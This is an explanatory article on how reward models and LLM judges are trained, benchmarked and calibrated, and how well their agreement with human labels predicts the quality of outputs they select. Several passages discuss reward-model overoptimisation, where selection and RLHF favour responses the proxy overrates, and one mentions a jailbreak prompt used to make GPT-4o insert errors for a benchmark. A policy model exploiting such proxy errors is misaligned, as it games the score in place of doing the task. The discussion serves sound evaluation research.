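# Reward-model scores and human judgments: what agreement statistics show about selected outputs

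## Reward models and the selection of outputs by score

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models because most of what people ask of a language model (a summary, some advice, a short story) has no single correct answer, and paying people to read every response is slow and expensive.

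Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with people. They set aside some human comparisons between two responses and count how often the response that people preferred also gets the higher score. Developers usually use the reward model to select from many responses written by a language model. They keep the highest-scoring responses or train the language model to write more like them. A reward model can do well on the agreement check and still pick poor responses. How closely agreement tracks the quality of the selected responses depends on the details of both the check and the selection.

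### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked for the better one; they released 64,832 comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons faster by having labellers rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36.

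Preference pairs can also be made in other ways. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes scales on which labellers mark how much better one response is than the other, though training usually keeps only which response was preferred. Some datasets start with a separate rating for each response and pair the top-rated one with a lower-rated one. In mathematics, a program can build pairs without a labeller by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. Where answers can't be checked this way, the label is only relative, so the preferred response may also be wrong, but less wrong than the other.

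To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance. A lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two means 88.

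A reward model is usually a language model whose word-predicting output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

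Only the difference between two scores enters that formula, and this has a consequence that matters later. Take a reward model r(x, y), for prompt x and response y, and add to every score a constant c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

so every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the training penalty. The constant can be 3 for one prompt and −40 for the next. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a lemma and call it a well-known case of under-specification. Comparisons within prompts cannot settle whether a score of 2 on a cooking question and a score of 2 on a legal question stand for equal quality. Developers do often shift the scores to a convenient zero. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, set the average score of their labellers'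 own demonstrations to zero, but that fixes one number for the whole model and leaves the prompt-by-prompt constants free. A text on deep-learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

### Judges that write a verdict

Instead of training a reward model, many developers prompt a general language model to evaluate outputs. A model used this way is called a judge. Lambert reproduces an influential judge prompt written for the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The judge receives a question, two answers, and a list of qualities to consider, such as helpfulness and accuracy. It must disregard the order and length of the answers and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Other judges give numerical scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores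 Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score each response separately from 0 to 100.

A standard reward model always gives the same text the same score. A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict may give different verdicts on the same text, because the verdict depends on the sampled chain of reasoning. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) includes this dependence in its preference formula. A common remedy is to set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. Pairwise verdicts are also awkward for choosing among many responses, since 32 responses make 496 pairs. Judges and reward models otherwise do the same job, and "proxy score" refers to the output of either one when developers use it for selection or training.

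### Three uses of a proxy score

Suppose someone asks a language model to explain to a child why the sky is blue, and the model writes four responses. A reward model scores them, and a person rates each from 1 to 7. The scores and ratings are invented.

| Response | Proxy score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 1.2 | 6 |
| B: long and confident, with an error in the middle | 2.0 | 4 |
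| C: correct but too technical for a child | 0.3 | 3 |
| D: mostly off the topic | −0.5 | 2 |

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-n, which samples n responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The language model that writes the responses is the policy, and the n responses are the candidate pool. Best-of-n uses more computation per prompt but does not change the policy. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products.

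Here best-of-4 returns B, which has a human rating of 4. A random pick would have averaged 3.75, and the best response, A, has a rating of 6. The scores put five of the six possible pairs in the right order, but the selection depended on the pair they got wrong, A and B. For that pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a 69 percent chance of being preferred. Ordering C and D correctly raised the agreement figure but did not affect which response the user received. One made-up prompt cannot show how often this happens.

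Developers also use reward models to filter datasets. They score responses to many prompts, keep the best, and often train the policy further on those responses, a procedure known as rejection sampling. Lambert distinguishes keeping the top response for each prompt from keeping the highest-scoring responses overall. In a worked example with five prompts and four responses each, selecting the highest scores overall takes two responses from one prompt and none from another.

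Under the overall rule, the prompt-level constant affects which responses are kept. If we add a second prompt to the sky example, with four responses scoring 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2, and keep the top four of the eight, two come from each prompt. Adding 3 to all the sky scores changes no comparison within either prompt, but the filter then keeps all four sky responses, including the one that is mostly off topic.

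Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect on real ratings. They took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, with four responses each and human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the highest-scoring 30 percent of responses. Across six reward models, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the ratings themselves. They then subtracted a constant from the scores for each prompt, equal to the average score of other responses generated for that prompt. This did not change the rankings within prompts, so it could not affect pairwise accuracy or best-of-n selection. But the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the reward model. The raw scores must therefore have carried some information about which prompts had the better responses. The largest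 drop came from a reward model trained only on pairs, an objective that does not directly train a model to capture that information.

The third use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. In the sky example, training would make responses like B more common, along with whatever features of B led to its score.

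Without a constraint, this process can push the policy towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original one. To compute it, one takes responses written by the new policy, divides each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the original, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two policies behave identically and large if the new policy often writes things that the original would almost never have written. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the outputs close to the reward model's training data. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a prompt-level constant to the reward leaves the best policy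 under this penalised objective unchanged, because the bonus is the same whatever the policy writes.

Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of outputs, even though it changes no weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the KL divergence this produces as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. KL divergence is good for comparing weaker with stronger selection by one method but poor for comparing methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to reach similar results.

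### Checked on one set of responses, used on another

The pairs in a validation set come from a fixed collection of responses, which ordinarily were not chosen for their high reward-model scores. In all three uses, a response is selected because it scored highly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that researchers usually estimate accuracy on benchmark pairs with diverse prompts, while reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to outputs of the current policy. For InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons involved responses from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

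Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the problem objective mismatch. Developers train a reward model to agree with held-out preferences, then assume that it is also a suitable target for optimisation, but the procedure does not test this assumption. Landesberg describes teams doing the same with judges. They look at one overall agreement figure and, if it seems decent, assume the judge is safe to optimise against.

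Selecting responses by score tends to collect overestimates, because one way for a response to get a very high score is for the reward model to overestimate it. If the model's errors were small everywhere, or unrelated to its scores, good agreement on ordinary pairs would carry over fairly well to the selected responses. Collecting new human comparisons on the new policy's outputs helps, and Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure to be repeated in this way, though each repetition requires another round of labelling.

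### What the scores are compared with

Any claim about how good the selected responses are needs a reference rating that was not used to select them. Studies use three quite different kinds of reference rating.

Human ratings are closest to what a reward model is supposed to predict. They may be scores for single responses, like the 1-to-7 quality ratings that Ouyang and colleagues collected, or votes between two responses. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Human ratings are expensive, and people disagree with one another.

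Verified correctness relies on a check instead of opinion, such as running a program against its tests or matching a final answer to the known one. Frick and colleagues also used this method, with 32 responses per prompt from the same language model. Style cannot affect such a label. However, the label exists only for tasks with checkable answers, and using it in place of human preference requires assuming that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, an assumption Frick and colleagues state. Lucky guesses also count as correct. Partly to limit them, Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts on which under 10 percent of the responses were right.

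The remaining option is to replace the human with a "gold" reward model. Gao and colleagues did this because measuring small effects precisely would have taken too many human labels. As the gold model, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then selected outputs with the smaller models and scored them with the gold model. Because these labels cost almost nothing, they could run best-of-n with n as high as 60,000.

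The experiment measures how far the smaller model's scores drift from the gold model's. The gold model is also an imperfect predictor of human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models from the same project and found that they matched the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6 percent of the time. If the gold model and the smaller model both overrate long answers, for example, the experiment will record no error. Papers don't always use separate terms for these different references. Landesberg uses "oracle" for scores that came with a dataset, for correct answers to mathematics problems, and for labels from GPT-5.2, depending on the experiment.

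## Measuring accuracy on held-out preference pairs

The usual measure of agreement on held-out pairs is pairwise accuracy. Calculating it is mostly counting, but a few small decisions can change the result by several percentage points, and the choice of test pairs can change it by thirty.

### From scores to a percentage

The test pairs should come from prompts that the reward model never saw in training. Holding back pairs at random is not enough when the pairs come from rankings, because some pairs from a ranking would end up in the training data and others in the test. A reward model that has learned that response A beats B and that B beats C can then order A and C correctly without having learned anything useful about new prompts. Test prompts can also leak into training data through other benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took most of their prompts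 from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked them against twenty widely used evaluations to rule out overlap.

The reward model then scores each response separately, and a pair counts as correct if the preferred response scores higher. Write D for the set of test pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Then

accuracy(r, D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[ r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻) ]

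where the sum runs over all pairs in D and 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Random scores give 50 percent. A judge that compares two responses directly has no scores to subtract, so researchers count how often its verdict matches the label, after shuffling which response comes first.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines accuracy with a strict inequality, so a tied score counts as wrong. This matters little for a standard reward model, whose scores have many decimal places, but a good deal for a judge that rates responses from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that such judges tend to give several candidates the same rating. Suppose a judge orders 600 of 1,000 pairs correctly, orders 200 wrongly and ties on 200. Its accuracy is 60 percent if ties count as errors, 70 percent if each tie earns half a point, and 75 percent if ties are excluded. Malik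 and colleagues give partial credit for ties. Researchers also have to decide how to treat ties among the labels. Frick and colleagues leave out votes in which a visitor called the two answers equal, which removes pairs that people found hard to separate.

Most benchmarks cover several domains, so the overall score depends on how each domain is weighted. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) weights most subsets by their number of prompts, but it raises the weight of mathematics to match code and gives a group of older preference datasets half the weight of the other sections. Malik and colleagues weight six domains equally, although the domains range from 102 to 495 prompts. The best reward model in their 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1 with equal weights. It would score 88.7 if the domains were weighted by number of prompts, because it does best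 in two of the largest.

The result also needs a confidence interval. For 1,000 independent pairs and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 0.0145

and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 67.2 to 72.8 percent. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs.

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, because a reward model that mis-scores one response will often rank every pair containing it wrongly. If the 1,000 pairs came three to a prompt, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes for the same prompt, the variance of the accuracy estimate would double and the interval would widen from about ±2.8 to ±4.0 points. A simple remedy is to resample whole prompts, with all their pairs, and measure how much the accuracy varies across resamples.

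Two reward models tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because only the pairs on which they differ affect the gap between their scores. Suppose one scores 72 percent and the other 70 percent on 1,000 pairs. If they differ on 100 pairs, the better model is correct on 60 of those and the other on 40, and the two-point gap has an interval of about ±2.0 points. If they differ on 300 pairs, the same gap has an interval of about ±3.4 points and could easily be due to chance.

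### One reward model, many accuracies

The formula depends on both the reward model and D. An accuracy figure estimates how often the reward model would be right on further pairs with the same kinds of prompts, sources of responses and kind of labeller. Without those details, the statement "this reward model is 85 percent accurate" is incomplete. For example, a reward model that correctly orders 95 percent of obvious pairs and 60 percent of close ones scores 88 percent on a test with four obvious pairs for every close one, and 67 percent on a test with the proportions reversed.

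The same reward model can score very differently on different test sets. In Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results, one 8-billion-parameter model got 99.4 percent on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 65.1 percent on the hard ones. Malik and colleagues tested their own reward models on several benchmarks. One built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 88.9 on RewardBench, 72.6 on RewardBench 2, 70.1 on RM-Bench, and 64.6 and 63.2 on the two halves of Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations.

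The benchmarks rank reward models in a similar order overall, but the order is less stable among the decent ones. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between the five sets of scores. But the 17 included some very poor models (the worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2), and a few extreme cases can produce a high correlation by themselves. Among the decent models, one scored 68.5 on RewardBench 2 and 61.8 on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, while another scored lower on the first (60.0) but higher on the second (63.5).

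### How the benchmarks build their pairs

An easy way to make a pair with a reliable label is to take one response from a strong language model and one from a weak one. Lambert and colleagues did this for much of RewardBench's chat section, with pairs such as GPT-4 Turbo against the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. But strong and weak models differ in many ways, so a reward model can rank a pair correctly by detecting the strong model's polish rather than the right answer. RewardBench's mathematics pairs have a similar weakness because they compare human-written solutions with faulty ones from a language model.

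Liu and colleagues built most of RM-Bench from the outputs of a single model, GPT-4o. In one of their examples, a reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence. The reward model therefore ranked the correct sentence above the short false one, by 0.01 points, but below the longer false one.

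To separate content from style, Liu and colleagues rewrote every response in three forms: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the preferred, correct response with each version of the rejected, incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style in three, and the incorrect response does in the other three. When the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, even leading reward models of 2024 did worse than guessing, with an average accuracy of 46.6 percent.

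Human votes have no such control for style. Frick and colleagues included a dummy "reward model" that always prefers the longer answer, and it agreed with 59.8 percent of the votes, a higher rate than five of the trained reward models they tested. On pairs where the shorter answer won, it agreed with 6.1 percent. GPT-4o, the best single judge on the full set at 67.7 percent, agreed with only 52.7 percent on those pairs. So a good part of the agreement with human votes may come from a shared preference for longer answers, and the overall figure depends on how often the longer answer wins.

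Accuracy also depends on how far apart the two responses are in quality. RewardBench contains three sets of pairs from MT-Bench, whose answers are rated out of 10. The easy set pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1, the medium set pairs 9s with answers rated 2 to 5, and the hard set pairs 7s and 8s with 5s and 6s. All three test the same skill, but when a reward model chooses among several answers from one good language model, most pairs will be at least as close in quality as those in the hard set.

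Errors in test answers can be natural or deliberately induced. For RM-Bench's chat pairs, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. Malik and colleagues compared the two kinds when they built the factuality part of RewardBench 2. Reward models were worst at rejecting answers with ordinary mistakes and better at rejecting answers written under instructions to include subtle ones. Since a policy in use makes ordinary mistakes, a test built from induced errors probably overstates the reward model's accuracy. Malik and colleagues still used both kinds, because natural errors alone would have left them with too few prompts.

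Frick and colleagues avoid induced errors. The correctness half of their Preference Proxy Evaluations draws on five existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered their own sample of prompts, with 32 responses per prompt, and 2,555 prompts remained after filtering. To measure pairwise accuracy, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The human half consists of the Chatbot Arena votes, which 6,120 people cast on answers from 20 popular chat models. Most of those models had already gone through RLHF, and Frick and colleagues chose them partly because they expected the answers to be hard to tell apart.

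RMB (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 real-world scenarios, divided into helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels come from a language model acting as judge, so a high score means that the reward model agrees with another model. RMB has a pairwise test and a stricter one, which *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes as ranking the best response above every other response in a list.

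| Benchmark | Responses compared | Source of the label | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Often a strong model against a weak one, or correct code against buggy code | Existing ratings and known answers, with human checks | 2,985 pairs |
| RM-Bench | Mostly one model, in three styles | Human fact-checks, program tests, known answers | Nine comparisons per prompt |
| RewardBench 2 | Twenty models, with natural and induced errors | Programs, model judges and manual checks | One right answer among four |
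| RMB | Model-written answers in 49 scenarios | A model judge | Pairs, and best response in a list |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human | Two of 20 popular chat models | One visitor's vote | 16,038 pairs |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 32 answers from one model | Automatic checks | Pairs, and selection from up to 32 |

In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, a reward model gets a prompt right only if it scores the one correct answer above all three wrong ones, so random scores succeed 25 percent of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, is small and works differently. Some wrong answers are about a related subject, and others break a precise instruction such as "answer without the letter u".

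A four-way score and a pairwise score on the same material can differ widely. Suppose each four-way prompt is split into three pairs, each matching the correct response with one of the wrong ones, and a reward model gets 90 percent of the pairs right. It makes an average of 0.3 errors per prompt. If no prompt has more than one error, 30 percent of prompts contain an error and the four-way score is 70 percent. If every prompt with an error has all three pairs wrong, only 10 percent of prompts contain errors and the four-way score is 90 percent. Pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases, but in best-of-4 selection the first reward model would pick a wrong answer three times as often as the second.

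### Levels in 2026

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of judges on three benchmarks in pairwise form: RewardBench 2, the human half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and HelpSteer3, in which several human annotators judge each pair. They split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs and dropped the Ties domain. The judges date from 2025, so the newest models may do better. "Thinking" marks versions that reason at length before giving a verdict.

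| Judge | RewardBench 2, as pairs | HelpSteer3 | Preference Proxy Evaluations, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 93.1 | 79.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 92.6 | 76.0 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0 | 78.1 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 91.9 | 77.5 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1 | 78.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 87.8 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Most of the 25-point gap between the first and last columns probably comes from differences in the pairs. In RewardBench 2, one answer is right and the other contains an error, breaks an instruction, misses the question or mishandles a safety issue. Malik and colleagues also kept factuality items only where GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same label, which makes the labels more reliable but also selects cases that are easy for language models to label. The votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations mostly compare two competent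 answers, and each label is a single visitor's choice. Another visitor might well have chosen differently.

Better language models have done little to raise accuracy at predicting human votes. In 2024, Frick and colleagues measured 67.7 percent for GPT-4o and 68.6 percent for an ensemble of judges. The best judge in Lai and colleagues' results reaches 69.8 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scores two points higher than its predecessor on RewardBench 2 but seven points lower on the votes. The two studies used different judging prompts, so small differences between their results mean little, but a judge's general ability does not seem to be what limits its accuracy on the votes.

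Training on the same kind of votes may help more. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on recent votes from the same website, again leaving out ties. An in-house reward model, trained on over five million human preference pairs, predicted the winner in 74.2 percent of everyday prompts and between 71.5 and 87.5 percent in three specialist domains. A public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, predicted the winner in 59.6 percent of the everyday prompts, although it scores 78.4 in the four-way format of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25. The samples are small, though. The 87.5 percent figure comes from 120 mathematics pairs and has a 95 percent interval of about 82 to 93.

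The top judges are hard to tell apart on RewardBench 2. Lai and colleagues note that scores cluster around 90 percent regardless of model size. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, is only about five points behind the leader. The pairwise version has roughly 5,300 pairs from 1,763 prompts, so a score of 92 percent has an interval of ±0.7 points if the pairs are independent and ±1.3 if each prompt counts as a single observation. Given these intervals, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 are effectively tied. Some of the pairs they still miss may be mislabeled, in which case a better judge would gain nothing or even lose points.

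A high average can also hide low accuracy in one domain. In Malik and colleagues' four-way results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 in mathematics but 61.9 on precise instructions, and the leading Skywork model ranged from 98.4 on staying with the question to 66.3 on precise instructions. Splitting items into pairs hides more errors, because a judge gets credit for each wrong answer it rejects, even if it prefers another wrong answer to the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1 percent on pairs and 79.5 in the original format, although the prompting and the mix of domains differed somewhat. Accuracy also counts a correct verdict reached for a bad reason as fully correct, which becomes important once a policy trains against the judge.

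Harder tests delay saturation. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for outside reward models than for models they had trained themselves, and they suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

### Calibration

Accuracy uses only the order of two scores. The Bradley–Terry formula also turns the gap between them into a predicted probability, which can be wrong even when the order is right. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response an 80 percent chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 80 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level.

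To check this, one sorts the test pairs into bins by the probability given to the favoured response, then compares each bin's average prediction with what people chose. If 200 pairs have predictions near 80 percent and people chose the favoured response in 140 of them, the observed rate is 70 percent, with an interval from about 64 to 76. The reward model is overconfident in that range. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over the bins:

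ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | observed rate_b − average prediction_b |

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and N the total.

A reward model can have any accuracy above chance and still be badly calibrated. Multiplying every score by three doesn't change the orderings, the accuracy or the best-of-n selections, but it turns a lead of 1.39 points, which corresponds to an 80 percent probability of being preferred, into a lead of 4.16 points, which corresponds to 98 percent. If a reward model is consistently overconfident, dividing its scores by a constant fitted on separate human choices can lower its probabilities without changing any ranking. Good calibration does not guarantee usefulness. A reward model that gives the higher-scored response a 70 percent probability in every pair, and is right 70 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify which verdicts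 to trust.

Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the test pairs. A reward model's 80 percent predictions may be correct about 80 percent of the time when it compares a strong model's answer with a weak model's, but the same reward model may be overconfident when both answers come from one model. Calibration matters most to developers who use the size of the score gap, for instance to decide which comparisons to send to a human.

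There is limited direct evidence on whether predicted probabilities match human votes on individual pairs. Frick and colleagues report a Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, but they compute it against the ranking of the 20 chat models, so it does not test predictions for individual pairs. Li and colleagues report calibration errors of 0.01 to 0.03 on pairs of open-ended answers. Their target probabilities come from reward-model scores, so the small errors show that their statistical model reproduces the reward model's preferences, not that it matches human votes. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 does test the size of score gaps. For a request like "name a color of the rainbow", a reward model earns credit if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among its scores for right ones. This test can detect a reward model that scores "red"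 far above "green", but it doesn't use data on how often people prefer each answer. Checking an 80 percent prediction requires either many pairs with similar predictions or many people voting on the same pair.

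## Disagreement among human labellers and the limits of agreement rates

Pairwise accuracy counts every mismatch with a human label as an error by the reward model, but some mismatches occur because the labeller made a mistake or because the two responses suit different people.

### How often people agree

In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often they agreed with each other and with the hired labellers. On pairs of summaries from a single model, two researchers agreed 73 percent of the time (±4 points), and a labeller and a researcher agreed 77 percent of the time (±2). Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72 percent of the time. These rates leave out comparisons where someone was indifferent. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest.

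For InstructGPT, which used a much wider range of prompts, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test that the first had passed, did so 77.3 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports agreement of about 63 percent and calls it poor, but that figure is for agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, and Anthropic had chosen the crowdworkers for their writing, not for their agreement with anyone.

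How ties are counted can affect agreement rates more than who the labellers are. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers. Pairs of them agreed on 63 percent of first-turn questions when "tie" counted as a possible vote, and on 81 percent when ties were left out. Agreement also depends on what labellers are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65 percent of the time. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference probably came from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

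Agreement appears no higher in more recent datasets with several labels per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels for two of these datasets. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, annotators preferred opposite responses in 39 percent of pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, with three to five people per pair, the share was 24 percent.

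### From an agreement rate to a ceiling

Suppose two labellers agree 75 percent of the time. How accurate could a perfect reward model be against their labels?

One way to answer is to assume that every pair has a better response and that each labeller independently picks the wrong one with the same probability e. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.75

which gives e = 0.146. A reward model that always identified the better response would match a labeller 85.4 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, label errors shrink the differences between reward models. If one model is truly right on 90 percent of pairs and another on 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', they score about 78 and 71.

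Now suppose instead that half the pairs are so clear that everyone chooses the same response, and that people choose at random on the other half. Two labellers agree on all of the clear pairs and on half of the others, which is again 75 percent. A reward model can match the random choices only half the time, so its best possible accuracy is also 75 percent. This is ten points lower than in the previous example, although the agreement rate is the same.

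These two cases turn out to be the extremes. For each pair, let d be the margin by which people prefer the more popular response, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. A random labeller then picks the popular response with probability (1 + d)/2, and averaging over pairs gives

agreement = (1 + mean of d²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + mean of d) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, its mean can't be smaller than the mean of d², nor larger than the square root of that mean. So if A is the agreement rate,

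A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

This holds for two-way choices by people drawn at random from one group, when the reward model knows nothing about who is choosing. Applied to the published rates, it gives these ranges:

| Labellers | Agreement | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF crowdworkers, one overall question | 61.65 | 61.7 to 74.1 |
| Summarization labellers | 72 | 72 to 83.2 |
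| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6 | 72.6 to 83.6 |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77.3 | 77.3 to 86.9 |
| MT-Bench experts, first turn, ties excluded | 81 | 81 to 89.4 |

The human agreement rate is therefore the lowest value the ceiling could have, but researchers often use it as the ceiling itself. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use tools, reports a "human-human ceiling" based on two annotators who agreed on 78.3 percent of 23 pairs. With so few pairs, even the agreement rate has a 95 percent interval from about 58 to 90 percent. The ceiling is unknown for the Chatbot Arena votes, on which judges have stalled near 70 percent, because each pair has only one vote.

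Extra labels on the same pairs help to narrow the range. If all disagreement among the summarization labellers came from independent slips at a single rate, the majority of three labellers would agree with another person about 78 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for a single labeller. If it all came from coin-flip pairs, extra votes would leave the figure at 72 percent. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. This is close to the first prediction, but the margins of error are several points wide, and the researchers were not simply additional labellers.

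Other data look more like the mixture. In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges compared the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts were flips, meaning they went against the judge's own majority. This is close to the 14.6 percent error rate calculated above, but the flips were spread very unevenly across pairs. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, never changed its verdict on eight pairs and went against its own majority more than 20 percent of the time on another eight. These flips come from rerunning language models, not from disagreements between people, but they show that an average flip rate reveals little about individual pairs.

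The MT-Bench study tried to measure the ceiling directly by comparing each human vote with the majority vote on the same question. The two matched 90 percent of the time on first-turn questions, excluding ties. This is slightly above the range in the table, probably because each person's vote also counted towards the majority. If two people chose at random, they would agree half the time, and the majority would match both votes. They would split the other half of the time, which the study scores as one half. The apparent ceiling would be 75 percent, even though nobody could predict a new vote with better than 50 percent accuracy.

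### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can also be high just because one label is very common. In 1884, John Finley published experimental tornado forecasts that were 96.6 percent correct. As Viola recounts in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), Finley's critics pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2 percent correct.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement beyond chance two raters achieve:

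κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would get 0, because the observed and expected agreement would both be 98.2 percent.

For preference pairs in random order, kappa adds almost no information to the raw agreement rate, A. Each position wins about half the time, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is about 0.5 and kappa is about 2A − 1. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76 percent of questions and had a kappa of 0.51, close to the 0.52 that formula gives. Correcting for chance matters much more for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", or for ratings that cluster at one end of a scale.

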